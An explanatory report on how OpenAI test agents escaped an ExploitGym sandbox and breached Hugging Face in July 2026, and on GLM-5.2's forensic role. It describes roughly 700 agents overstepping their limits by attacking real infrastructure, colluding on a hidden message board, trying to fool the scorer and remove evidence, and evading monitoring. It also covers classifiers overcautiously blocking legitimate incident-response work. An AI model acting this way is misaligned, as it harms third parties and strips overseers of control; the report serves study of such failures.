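# The Chinese model GLM-5.2 and the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

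## What happened at Hugging Face in July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that the American company OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the main website where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the agents and shut them out without knowing whose they were. When the American commercial models its staff tried first would not analyse the records of the attack, the staff used GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 21 July, OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own.

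OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. The Stack, a technology news site, found Hugging Face's public reliance on a Chinese model striking, partly because Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York. Z.ai is a Beijing company. *New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos* (Asokan, 2026) still uses its former name, Zhipu AI. Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers on 13 June 2026. Three days later, it released the model's weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change them, according to *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026).

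GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), run the model and modify it. Running a model on computers that the user controls is called self-hosting. OpenAI and its American rival Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the models instead. These hosted models run on the provider's computers, and customers reach them through an interface (an API) that the provider controls, so the provider can inspect and block what customers send.

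Providers use guardrails to stop models from helping with harmful requests. Developers build some guardrails into the model by training it to refuse. Others run outside the model, such as classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block any they classify as harmful.

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line. One model can power any number of agents at once, each with its own task and record of what it did. Some of the early confusion about the breach came from overlooking this. Incident response is the work of detecting, stopping, investigating and repairing a security breach. It includes containment (cutting off the attacker's access) and forensic analysis (reconstructing what the attacker did from records).

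### The test and the escape

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an AI agent can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Its 898 problems come from real flaws, including bugs in the Linux kernel and in Google's V8 JavaScript engine, according to the article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. To pass, an agent has to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that serves as proof that the attack worked. ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in OpenAI's run of the test.

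OpenAI had deliberately weakened the models' safeguards for the test. In its admission of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) explained that it runs such tests with reduced refusals, and without the classifiers used in its public products, to find the upper limit of what a model can do. A model that declined half the problems would look weaker than it is. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a later experiment in which the company gave the models the software and standing instructions used in the public ChatGPT. This could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

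OpenAI relied instead on isolation. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer without direct access to the internet. The one opening was an internal service for fetching software packages, and the agents found previously unknown flaws in it that let them escape the sandbox.

The agents tried so hard partly because of the problems they were given. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 problems had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model, and some of those may have no solution. The agents rarely gave up on them. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but they found a way to leave messages for one another in the package service. Of the problems they discussed there, 93% came from the unsolved 198.

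Agents had done similar things before July. During training runs in May, they began leaving each other notes in the same service, and on 26 May some of them reached the internet through it. A team at OpenAI noticed signs of both around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in an ExploitGym run. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity took the service down. OpenAI's repair also wiped the messages, but the leaders of the response did not realise what the messages had been. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board.

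The agents then guessed that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test. On 10 July, one agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. On Saturday 11 July, agents uploaded a malicious dataset, which exposed secrets when Hugging Face's machines processed it. They used other flaws to run commands on those machines and move deeper into the company's systems.

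Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that this was out of bounds. One wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," and paused. After another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent carried on as if someone with authority had approved. A few others refused to take part and left the board.

Hugging Face's investigators concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI's first statement gave the same explanation, which now looks incomplete. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how the agents worked out within hours how to generate the flag, or answer, for any problem. But the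 agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating. According to the report, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

OpenAI's version of the test contained no such check. The agents could have submitted the flags they had, and the intrusion did not raise their scores. OpenAI's August account still lists the search for solutions as a main reason for the intrusion, and Wijk and colleagues' evidence does not rule it out for some agents. Stealing the answers better explains how the agents came to look at Hugging Face than why hundreds of them stayed.

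### Scale and damage

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the attackers and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The recovered actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, according to the company's summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

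That total covers only the actions Hugging Face could recover, largely from logs on an outside computer that the agents had taken over as a base, so the true number is probably higher. It also includes many actions that took place outside Hugging Face. By noze's daily figures, 4,914 of the actions, more than a quarter, fall on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had entered Hugging Face's production systems (the ones that run the live service).

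Once inside, they ran commands on 41 dataset-processing machines, according to OpenAI's technical report. They took complete control of at least one server and gained the equivalent of administrator access to a connected cluster of machines. They also collected production credentials, which Hugging Face's services use to identify themselves to one another, and downloaded four private code repositories.

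The damage to customers was much smaller. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym or a related test called CyberGym. The only customer records the agents read were technical data about search queries. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had already reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, the applications that users run on the site. The company had also checked its published software and found it clean. The lack of evidence of tampering is probably the most important finding about the damage, because people download models from Hugging Face to run on their own machines, and a corrupted model could have carried the attack to them.

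In its first statement, in July, OpenAI overstated one part of the breach by saying that the models took test solutions from Hugging Face's "production database". According to *Hugging Face Breach*, by the security company SOC Prime, network restrictions blocked the agents' attempts to connect to the site's main database, and they instead reached an internal database for serving datasets, which held the five datasets in question. But the July statement also left out something OpenAI disclosed in August, that some of its agents had copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset there.

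During the incident, the agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They read from two of the accounts, relayed traffic through another and stored data in the last.

### One agent or seven hundred

In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the attack to "an autonomous AI agent system" that moved through its clusters "over a weekend". Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) repeated both details. Six weeks later, the count of agents involved was about 700.

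The breach took place roughly over a weekend, if we count only the part that Hugging Face saw first. The agents entered its production systems on Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face cut them off about two and a half days later, on Monday 13 July. The whole recovered campaign, including the preparation on other people's computers, began on Thursday 9 July and lasted about four and a half days. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that Hugging Face later corrected its wording about the weekend.

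Hugging Face saw the attack from outside, through the commands that arrived and the logs on the computer the attackers used as their base. Those records would not have clearly shown whether one agent or many were at work. Hugging Face's first disclosure did mention a "swarm" of short-lived sandboxes, but the evidence for the number of agents was on the message board inside OpenAI's network. Even Hugging Face's detailed timeline of late July still refers to "the agent". OpenAI's admission named two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, which a reader could easily mistake for two agents. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) presented the new figure as a correction of "one or two".

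Wijk and colleagues had far better material. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in all and received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Starting on 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Roughly 1,200 of them had used the board by 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent designed the malicious dataset, and within hours hundreds were using the method. Another acted as a coordinator and gave out hundreds of assignments, though mostly for the wider effort to fool the scorer.

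In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out roughly 5% of the activity. The unreleased model carried out most of the rest.

The figure of "about 700" is best treated as a good estimate. Even if it is off by a hundred, many agents were involved. The investigators could not read so many long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call often unreliable. They also lacked data on a small fraction of the relevant activity. They took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they flag in the text.

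According to the same report, many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, the day before Hugging Face cut off access, and the investigators could not establish why. Noze's daily figures show that recovered activity fell by about half from the 11th to the 12th.

### How the facts came out

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on Thursday 16 July, having already reported it to law enforcement. It did not know which model was behind the intrusion. It thought the model might be a hosted one whose user had bypassed its guardrails or an open-weight one with no restrictions, but did not consider that the intrusion might have come from a leading laboratory's own test.

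OpenAI also did not know that its own agents were behind the breach. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The agents were still active then. After being shut out of Hugging Face, they had turned back to OpenAI's internal network, where they eventually gained full administrator access to a research cluster. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's security staff to them.

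OpenAI learned of the connection to Hugging Face the next day, almost by accident. Its staff had found Hugging Face credentials during their own investigation and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because the attacker had used them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) takes this detail from a talk that OpenAI gave in August. The admission of 21 July had said only that OpenAI's security team discovered the anomalous activity internally, which is true of the activity on OpenAI's network but omits how the company learned of the connection to Hugging Face.

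In that admission, OpenAI called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident" and described the second model as "pre-release" and "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol. A week later, it said the model was a research prototype that it had never intended to release and had since deactivated.

Hugging Face's technical timeline followed on 27 July, according to noze. Forlini gives 29 July, but *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) already linked to it on the 28th. The timeline supplied the figures on actions and clusters and the detailed account of the damage. On 3 August the technology site TechRadar put the Chinese model at the centre of the story. OpenAI first told the public about the message board two days later, at the Black Hat security conference, and nobody published a count of the agents until more than three weeks after TechRadar's article.

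On 26 August, OpenAI published its 37-page final report, and METR and Redwood Research published their joint 91-page one. OpenAI conceded that some early signals should have triggered a response sooner. It also calculated that the monitoring it had in place by the time of the report, which reads the agents' reasoning as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. No such monitor was running during the July test. METR and Redwood could not check claims of this kind because their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour but not safeguards, the extent of the compromise or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

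The legal consequences are still undecided. Schneier, a security expert, asked in early August why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped its author's control. The European Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December 2026 over agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms, and could fine the two companies up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

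## What did GLM-5.2 do, and did it stop the attack?

Hugging Face's security staff, not GLM-5.2, stopped the attack by cutting the OpenAI agents off from the company's internal network. GLM-5.2 then helped the staff work out what the agents had done. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* gives the same order of events, following Hugging Face's timeline. Many headlines in July and August wrongly credited GLM-5.2 with "containing" or "stopping" the agents, when its role was forensic analysis.

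GLM-5.2 decoded data that the agents had scrambled, which roughly quadrupled the number of stolen secrets (keys, passwords and login tokens) that Hugging Face knew about.

### Who detected and contained the attack?

AI did help detect the attack. Hugging Face uses a language model to pick out real warnings from its daily security alerts, and its disclosure of 16 July credited this system with connecting several signals and flagging the breach. The disclosure does not name the model, and the name does not seem to have been published since. It could in principle have been GLM-5.2, but Hugging Face mentions GLM-5.2 only when describing the later analysis. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* also treats detection and analysis as separate jobs.

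Accounts differ on why the alert did not get a fast enough response. According to noze, Hugging Face's security tools picked up signs of the attack but failed to connect them while it was going on. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, concluded from the same timeline that the system did connect the signals but gave the alert too low a priority to page the staff on call. Hatagale's reading fits Hugging Face's disclosure better, since the company wrote there that connecting the signals exposed the breach. The agents had broken in on a Saturday, and Hugging Face wrote that it had since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

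By the time the staff stepped in, the agents were hard to remove. They had set up self-restarting programs on eleven machines, so deleting the programs one by one would not have worked. The agents also passed commands through more than a hundred disposable addresses on a public website, and Hatagale points out that closing one channel would only have moved the traffic to another. The staff disabled the renderer, the part of the dataset-processing system that had been running the agents' code, and cut off the agents' access to the internal network. They also rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials.

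According to noze, the last recorded action came on 13 July, after staff had cut network access. This timing is strong evidence about GLM-5.2's role, because the log it analysed runs up to that action, and no model could have analysed the whole log until the attack on Hugging Face was over. In a passage that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face says it retrieved some of the evidence, records from the agents' outside base, during its "counter-intervention to stop the intrusion".

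GLM-5.2 may have helped contain the attack in a smaller way, by showing which credentials to revoke. An attacker who still holds a working key can come back. OpenAI's technical report describes this happening on OpenAI's own network on 19 July, when agents found key material left over from an earlier break-in and used it to regain administrator access to the package service. A longer list of stolen credentials would have made a similar return to Hugging Face less likely. But Hugging Face had also begun to replace other secrets as a precaution, so it is unclear how much protection the list added.

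If "stopping" the agents means ending their runs, OpenAI stopped them about a week later. It began shutting down its ExploitGym runs after the alert of 19 July and blocked the test completely the next day. By 23 July it had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, but it later found one more version and shut that down on 29 July.

### How did GLM-5.2 analyse the records?

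Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers after hosted models refused much of the work. It used the model to power analysis agents that went through the full log of more than 17,000 events. Other models probably contributed too, since Hugging Face's summary refers to "open-weights models, in particular" GLM-5.2.

Hugging Face first had to put the events in order. It matched the logs from the agents' outside base, which showed the commands they had sent, with its own logs, which showed what its machines had done at the same time. An investigator can compare the two to tell whether a command worked.

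The resulting timeline shows how a limited break-in became a serious one. At 19:53 UTC on 11 July, the agents gained full control of a machine by creating a program with access to all its files. At 22:43, they used one stolen credential to gain administrator access to several clusters of machines at once. Hugging Face had mistakenly attached that credential to a group with almost unlimited rights. Noze considers this old configuration error more important than any of the previously unknown software flaws the agents exploited.

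Many of the payloads (the code and data that the agents sent to make Hugging Face's systems follow their instructions) were unreadable at first. The agents had split data into pieces, compressed it and scrambled it with a key, a secret value that works like a password. They hid some pieces in public datasets on Hugging Face's site.

A harmless example shows how the scrambling works. Suppose someone wants to hide the words TEA AT FOUR using the number 23 as the key. Computers store each character as a number, and each number as a row of ones and zeros. The XOR operation compares a character with the key digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. The letter T is 84, or 01010100, and the key is 00010111. XOR combines them into 01000011, or 67, which is the letter C. Doing the same to every character and splitting the message into three gives the pieces below, where _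 marks a space.

| Piece | Original text | Stored text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | TEA_ | CRV7 |
| 2 | AT_F | VC7Q |
| 3 | OUR | XBE |

Someone who searched the logs for "TEA" would now find nothing. To read the message, an analyst has to find the three pieces, put them in order (CRV7VC7QXBE) and apply the key again, because a second XOR with the same key undoes the first. The agents also compressed their data, which this example leaves out.

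The harder part is noticing that scattered scraps of text belong together, and finding the key. The agents had accidentally leaked the key across their own logs, according to Hatagale, and GLM-5.2 recovered it from there and worked out the scrambling method. XOR with a reused key is an old, simple technique, not a strong code, and an experienced analyst would probably have recognised it. GLM-5.2's main advantage was that it could quickly apply the method to a huge number of payloads.

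The decoding lengthened the list of stolen secrets. According to noze, a plain search of the logs had found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face eventually recovered. Most were login tokens, short pieces of data that let software prove its identity without a password. The list may still be incomplete, because Hugging Face deciphered only "most" of the payloads.

GLM-5.2 also helped build tools for the investigation, including an interface for examining the agents' traces. Staff could have used this interface to look up the commands behind the model's conclusions, though it is unclear how often they did.

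The analysis agents also had to separate real damage from decoys, actions that looked significant but had no effect. Hugging Face's disclosure gives no examples of decoys, but the sorting was necessary because most of what the attacking agents tried achieved nothing. Hatagale counts only 56 actions that moved data out, about 0.3% of the total.

Hugging Face could check some of the conclusions about damage against ordinary security records. According to noze, network traffic records ruled out bulk copying from the internal database that the agents had reached. Those records would have shown a large theft even if the model had misread the log and missed it.

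OpenAI's technical report is a further check on Hugging Face's timeline, since OpenAI could see the attack from the attacker's side. It describes the same two ways in and the same escalation from one compromised program to several clusters in under 13 hours. OpenAI published a month after Hugging Face's timeline and may have drawn on it, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

The credentials that led OpenAI to the connection are better evidence, because Hugging Face had already replaced two of them when OpenAI got in touch. Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the network name of OpenAI's package service. This suggests that the reconstruction was broadly right, but it doesn't show how many credentials or actions GLM-5.2 missed.

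### Did hours really replace days?

Hugging Face wrote in its disclosure that AI analysis let it do "in hours what would usually take days". This is the company's own estimate, and it published no measurements to support it.

The estimate is plausible. At one minute per action, an analyst would need 293 hours, or about 37 eight-hour days, to go through the log of about 17,600 actions. A team of ten would need most of a working week. Scrambled payloads would take much longer, though analysts could save time by handling similar actions together. The dates also fit, since Hugging Face published its disclosure three days after the last action, and by then it had tried the hosted models, switched to GLM-5.2 and put together a first timeline.

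However, the hours probably cover only a first pass. On 16 July, Hugging Face was still assessing whether the agents had reached customer or partner data, and its detailed timeline took another 11 days. A quick list of suspicious events and stolen credentials is very useful in the first days after a breach, but a company also has to tell customers what happened to their data, which took longer.

There is less evidence about accuracy. The disclosure gives no error rate, describes no human check of the model's conclusions and does not compare GLM-5.2 with another model on the same records. Noze and Hatagale examined the later timeline in detail, and neither reports any such test. Without a comparison, it is hard to say how much of the time saved was due to GLM-5.2 in particular. A hosted American model might have done the work faster or better if its guardrails had allowed it, and a smaller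 open-weight model might have been good enough, especially once someone had found the key.

GLM-5.2 may have misjudged some of the thousands of events it read, which is easy for a model to do. The METR and Redwood researchers found errors by their own analysis agents, though they had different material and were asking harder questions about why the agents they studied acted as they did. Hugging Face could check GLM-5.2's accuracy with little effort by having people review a random sample of a few hundred actions and publishing how often they disagreed with the model.

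The evidence also had gaps. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an outside investigation published in September, used public traces to identify many agent behaviours that nobody had reported before, including attempts by the agents to remove evidence of their work. Hugging Face may have known about some of these behaviours without publishing them. No model can reconstruct an action from a record that no longer exists, so even a perfect reading of the log would have left the account incomplete.

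### How did the press report it?

The confusion about GLM-5.2's role probably began with Hugging Face's own disclosure. The company opened by saying it had "detected and dissected" the attack largely with its own AI. Further down, it wrote that AI analysis had let it "match the adversary's speed", which sounds like responding to the attack in real time, although the sentence is about reading logs. It listed the steps that contained the attack without saying when they happened, and GLM-5.2 was the only model it named. A hurried reader could easily conclude that GLM-5.2 had stopped the attack.

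Other reporters working from the same text got the order of events right. Axios wrote on 20 July that AI had helped to detect the intrusion and "later reconstruct how it happened". SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026), published the same day, has a misleading headline, but its text is more accurate and reports that Hugging Face had cut off the attacker and hardened its systems before turning to the log analysis.

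The Chinese technology press had already begun to give GLM-5.2 more credit. 华 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭攻击取证受阻，只能靠国产GLM 5.2救场？*, wrote on 20 July that GLM-5.2 finally helped Hugging Face complete its defence. The headline asks whether only the Chinese model could save the day. The article later describes the forensic work correctly.

The story grew much bigger after OpenAI's admission of 21 July, and the wording became stronger. Shen (2026) wrote in the South China Morning Post that GLM-5.2 had "helped contain" the attack, but the article's title, *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, left out "helped".

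Reuters' story, which AsiaOne carried on 23 July as *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), had a similar problem. It opens with a startup using the Chinese model "to rein in a rogue agent", but the next sentence correctly says that Hugging Face used the model to analyse data from the hack. Some outlets that retold the story strengthened the claim that the model reined in the agent. China Economic Review headlined its version *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). The News International's *Chinese AI model's role in OpenAI probe raises concerns over US guardrails* (2026) credited GLM-5.2 with "identifying and stopping" the agent, which also gave the model credit for the alert system's work.

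Chinese state media were only slightly less accurate than other outlets. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), published in Global Times, used the same phrase as Reuters in its headline and cited the Reuters story. It says that Hugging Face brought the model in to help analyse data. According to EconoTimes, the state news agency Xinhua presented GLM-5.2 as helping to resolve the crisis. That is defensible, since investigating a breach is part of resolving it, but many readers would take it to mean that the model ended the attack.

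International Business Times' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026), which ChinaTechNews reprinted as *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026), also got the sequence of events wrong. It says Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after OpenAI disclosed its own role, but Hugging Face had described GLM-5.2's work on 16 July, five days before OpenAI's disclosure. The full International Business Times headline says that a Chinese model "helped contain" the incident.

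TechRadar published Udinmwen's *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (2026) on 3 August. That headline is fair because it only describes the attention the model received. But TechRadar also wrote in a longer title that GLM-5.2 "contained" OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the page title that it "stops" the OpenAI model. In the description that appears when people share the link, the Chinese AI "rescues" Hugging Face.

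Hugging Face's detailed timeline had been public for a week when TechRadar published, so TechRadar had less excuse than the outlets that wrote in July. The longer title also leaves out the unreleased OpenAI model, although OpenAI had already disclosed that the model was involved.

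## Why did American models refuse to analyse the attack?

Hugging Face's requests contained large amounts of real attack code, so they looked like a hacker's requests. The only models Hugging Face is known to have named are Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable. The refusals probably came mostly from classifiers around these models. Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block some harmless requests along with the harmful ones. Anthropic's published rules class log analysis and incident response as harmless, so the refusals were mistakes under those rules.

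### Which models refused?

Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July referred only to "frontier models behind commercial APIs", meaning the most advanced hosted models, and didn't name any. To get help with the log, staff had to send these models attack commands, payloads and traces of the attackers' command-and-control channels, which carried orders to the machines they controlled. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests.

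The technical timeline of 27 July was more specific. Hugging Face had first tried Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* adds that both models refused "a large part" of the forensic work, which suggests they did some of it.

According to 鲍, in *被OpenAI的AI攻破之后，Hugging Face创始人刊文*, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf wrote in the Financial Times on 10 September that the staff had been using a commercial security tool that runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. If so, some of the refusals may have come from restrictions that the tool's maker had added. 鲍 describes the replacement model as a version of GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had adapted, while TechTrenches describes it as a compressed copy. Both descriptions could fit the same model.

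Hugging Face does not seem to have named any OpenAI model among those that refused. The evidence so far points only to Anthropic, although Willison guessed in July that the refusals came from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the disclosure refers to "providers" in the plural. OpenAI's models do refuse similar work, though. According to *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng's team met refusals from both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol when it asked for help securing its own software.

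### Did the model refuse, or did a classifier block it?

A hosted model can turn down a request in two ways, and they call for different remedies.

Developers train models to refuse by giving them examples of harmful requests and rewarding them for declining. The model then writes the refusal itself, in ordinary sentences, and whether it refuses can depend on the whole conversation. A user can therefore sometimes change the model's answer by explaining the purpose of a request.

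A classifier works outside the main model. In a typical design, it scores each request or answer for how likely it is to be harmful and blocks everything above a threshold. The provider can move the threshold without retraining the main model. If the classifier blocks a request, the main model may never receive it, even if it would have answered.

Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, reproduces the message Claude Code shows when a classifier blocks a request. The message, which looks like a technical fault, begins "API Error", says the request triggered restrictions on cyber content, links to an application form and suggests switching to an older model. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a similar block in May, during an attempt to analyse a worm (a self-spreading program) that was attacking Claude Code. Anthropic had introduced these real-time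 classifiers with Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

Classifiers probably caused most of the refusals, though some may have come from the models' training. Hugging Face wrote that guardrails "blocked" its requests, which fits a classifier better than a model declining in conversation, and both Opus and Fable had cyber classifiers at the time. We can't be sure because Hugging Face has not published the messages it received.

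Switching between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 might not have helped. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. Opus 4.8 has its own cyber classifiers, which could also block the same attack log.

### Why were the classifiers so strict?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, so Fable 5's safeguards had to stop the general public from using those abilities.

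The models were on the market for three days. On 12 June the US government put them under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. The jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

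Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed nothing dangerous. In its tests, weaker models such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the comparison is specific enough for others to repeat.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. Mythos 5 returned only for approved American organisations. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine programming and debugging.

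Fable 5 was already strict at launch, so the export controls cannot fully explain its strictness. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block requests "that we know are likely benign", as a buffer around the harmful ones. It calls this buffer a safety margin, and it made Fable 5's margin much larger than that of any earlier model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in the model's first days, even the question "What is protein?" led to a switch to a weaker model. Anthropic soon corrected the biology filter responsible.

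The margin also protects against jailbreaks. Most jailbreaks shift a classifier's boundary only slightly. If the boundary sits close to the harmful requests, a small shift lets some of them through, but with a wide margin it mostly lets through harmless requests that the classifier had been blocking as a precaution. Anthropic counts the Amazon technique among these minor jailbreaks.

The June events probably made Anthropic even less willing to risk a harmful answer. Wrongly blocking a request annoys a customer, but a single reported jailbreak had just taken the company's best models off the market for almost three weeks. OpenAI was under similar pressure. The Trump administration had initially asked it to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until it could offer assurances about the model's cyber guardrails (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*).

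Hugging Face sent its attack logs to Claude about two weeks after Fable 5 returned. In its coverage of the breach, The Stack cited Anthropic's statement about the safety margin before Hugging Face had named the models.

### How many harmless requests does a strict classifier block?

Even when a classifier is accurate, most of the requests it blocks can be harmless. Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 security requests, of which 1% are malicious, and its classifier blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 5% of the harmless ones.

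| Type of request | Total | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 |
| Benign | 990,000 | 49,500 | 940,500 |

The classifier blocks 95% of malicious requests and allows 95% of benign ones. Benign requests are 99 times as common, so about 84% of the requests it blocks are benign.

Now suppose the provider makes the classifier stricter, so that it catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 10% of benign ones. It stops 400 more malicious requests but also blocks 49,500 more benign ones, or about 124 for each extra malicious request. This could still be worth it if some of the 400 would have led to attacks on hospitals or power grids, but not if most came from beginners who could find the same help elsewhere.

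Wrongful blocks do more harm in a long investigation than in a short chat. In another invented example, an analysis needs 100 calls to a model, and each call has an independent 5% chance of being wrongly blocked. On average, five calls fail, and the chance that all 100 get through is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Even with a 1% chance per call, only about 37% of such analyses would finish without a block.

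Real blocks are not independent. A classifier would probably let through nearly every call about ordinary login records and block many that contain payloads. This makes a completely clean run more likely than the example suggests, but it also concentrates the gaps in the most important evidence. An analysis agent could skip the blocked calls and carry on, but its timeline would be missing the steps that explain how the attacker got in.

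### Why does a responder look like an attacker?

Better classifiers would reduce these errors, but a classifier that works only from the text cannot distinguish between two people who send the same request. Suppose someone sends a model a malicious program and a record of what happened when it ran, and asks what the program does and why its last connection failed. An investigator would ask this to understand a breach, but the program's author might ask it to fix a bug. The classifier gives both requests the same score, so any threshold either blocks both or lets both through.

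The investigator could add an explanation, such as "I work for the company that was attacked". The attacker could write that too.

This problem appears in the detailed rules Anthropic published after Fable 5's return, which sort security work into four categories, from prohibited to benign. Log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering (working out what a malicious program does) are benign, and Anthropic describes any blocks on them as likely false positives. But writing or debugging malware is prohibited, as is work on command-and-control channels or on disguising code. Breaking out of software containers and moving from one machine to another are "high-risk dual use", which the classifiers are also meant to block.

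Hugging Face's purpose was benign, but its material fell into the categories that the classifiers are meant to block. The log recorded agents taking over machines, moving between them and hiding stolen data. To read the hidden data, the investigators had to replicate the attackers' decoding scheme, and asking for help with that looks a lot like asking for help building part of the attack.

Anthropic recognises that the text of a request is often not enough to tell legitimate work from harmful work. Under its rules, the difference in high-risk work depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation. Anthropic planned to block such work on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust.

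Classifiers could still do better on requests like Hugging Face's. A log of thousands of finished, time-stamped actions looks more like evidence from a breach than a plan for one. A provider could also put more weight on the model's answer, since a list of stolen passwords that need replacing is much less useful to an attacker than a new working exploit. But attackers could learn to disguise their requests as logs, so a classifier that relied too heavily on the format would create a new jailbreak.

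### Do the limits only hurt American companies?

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, used the breach to argue against the limits. He wrote on X on 19 July that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble, and added, "We're only making ourselves less competitive." He also cited a developer who said that Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, had fixed 15 critical security bugs for $250 after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. SiliconANGLE notes that this was one user's claim, not a benchmark result.

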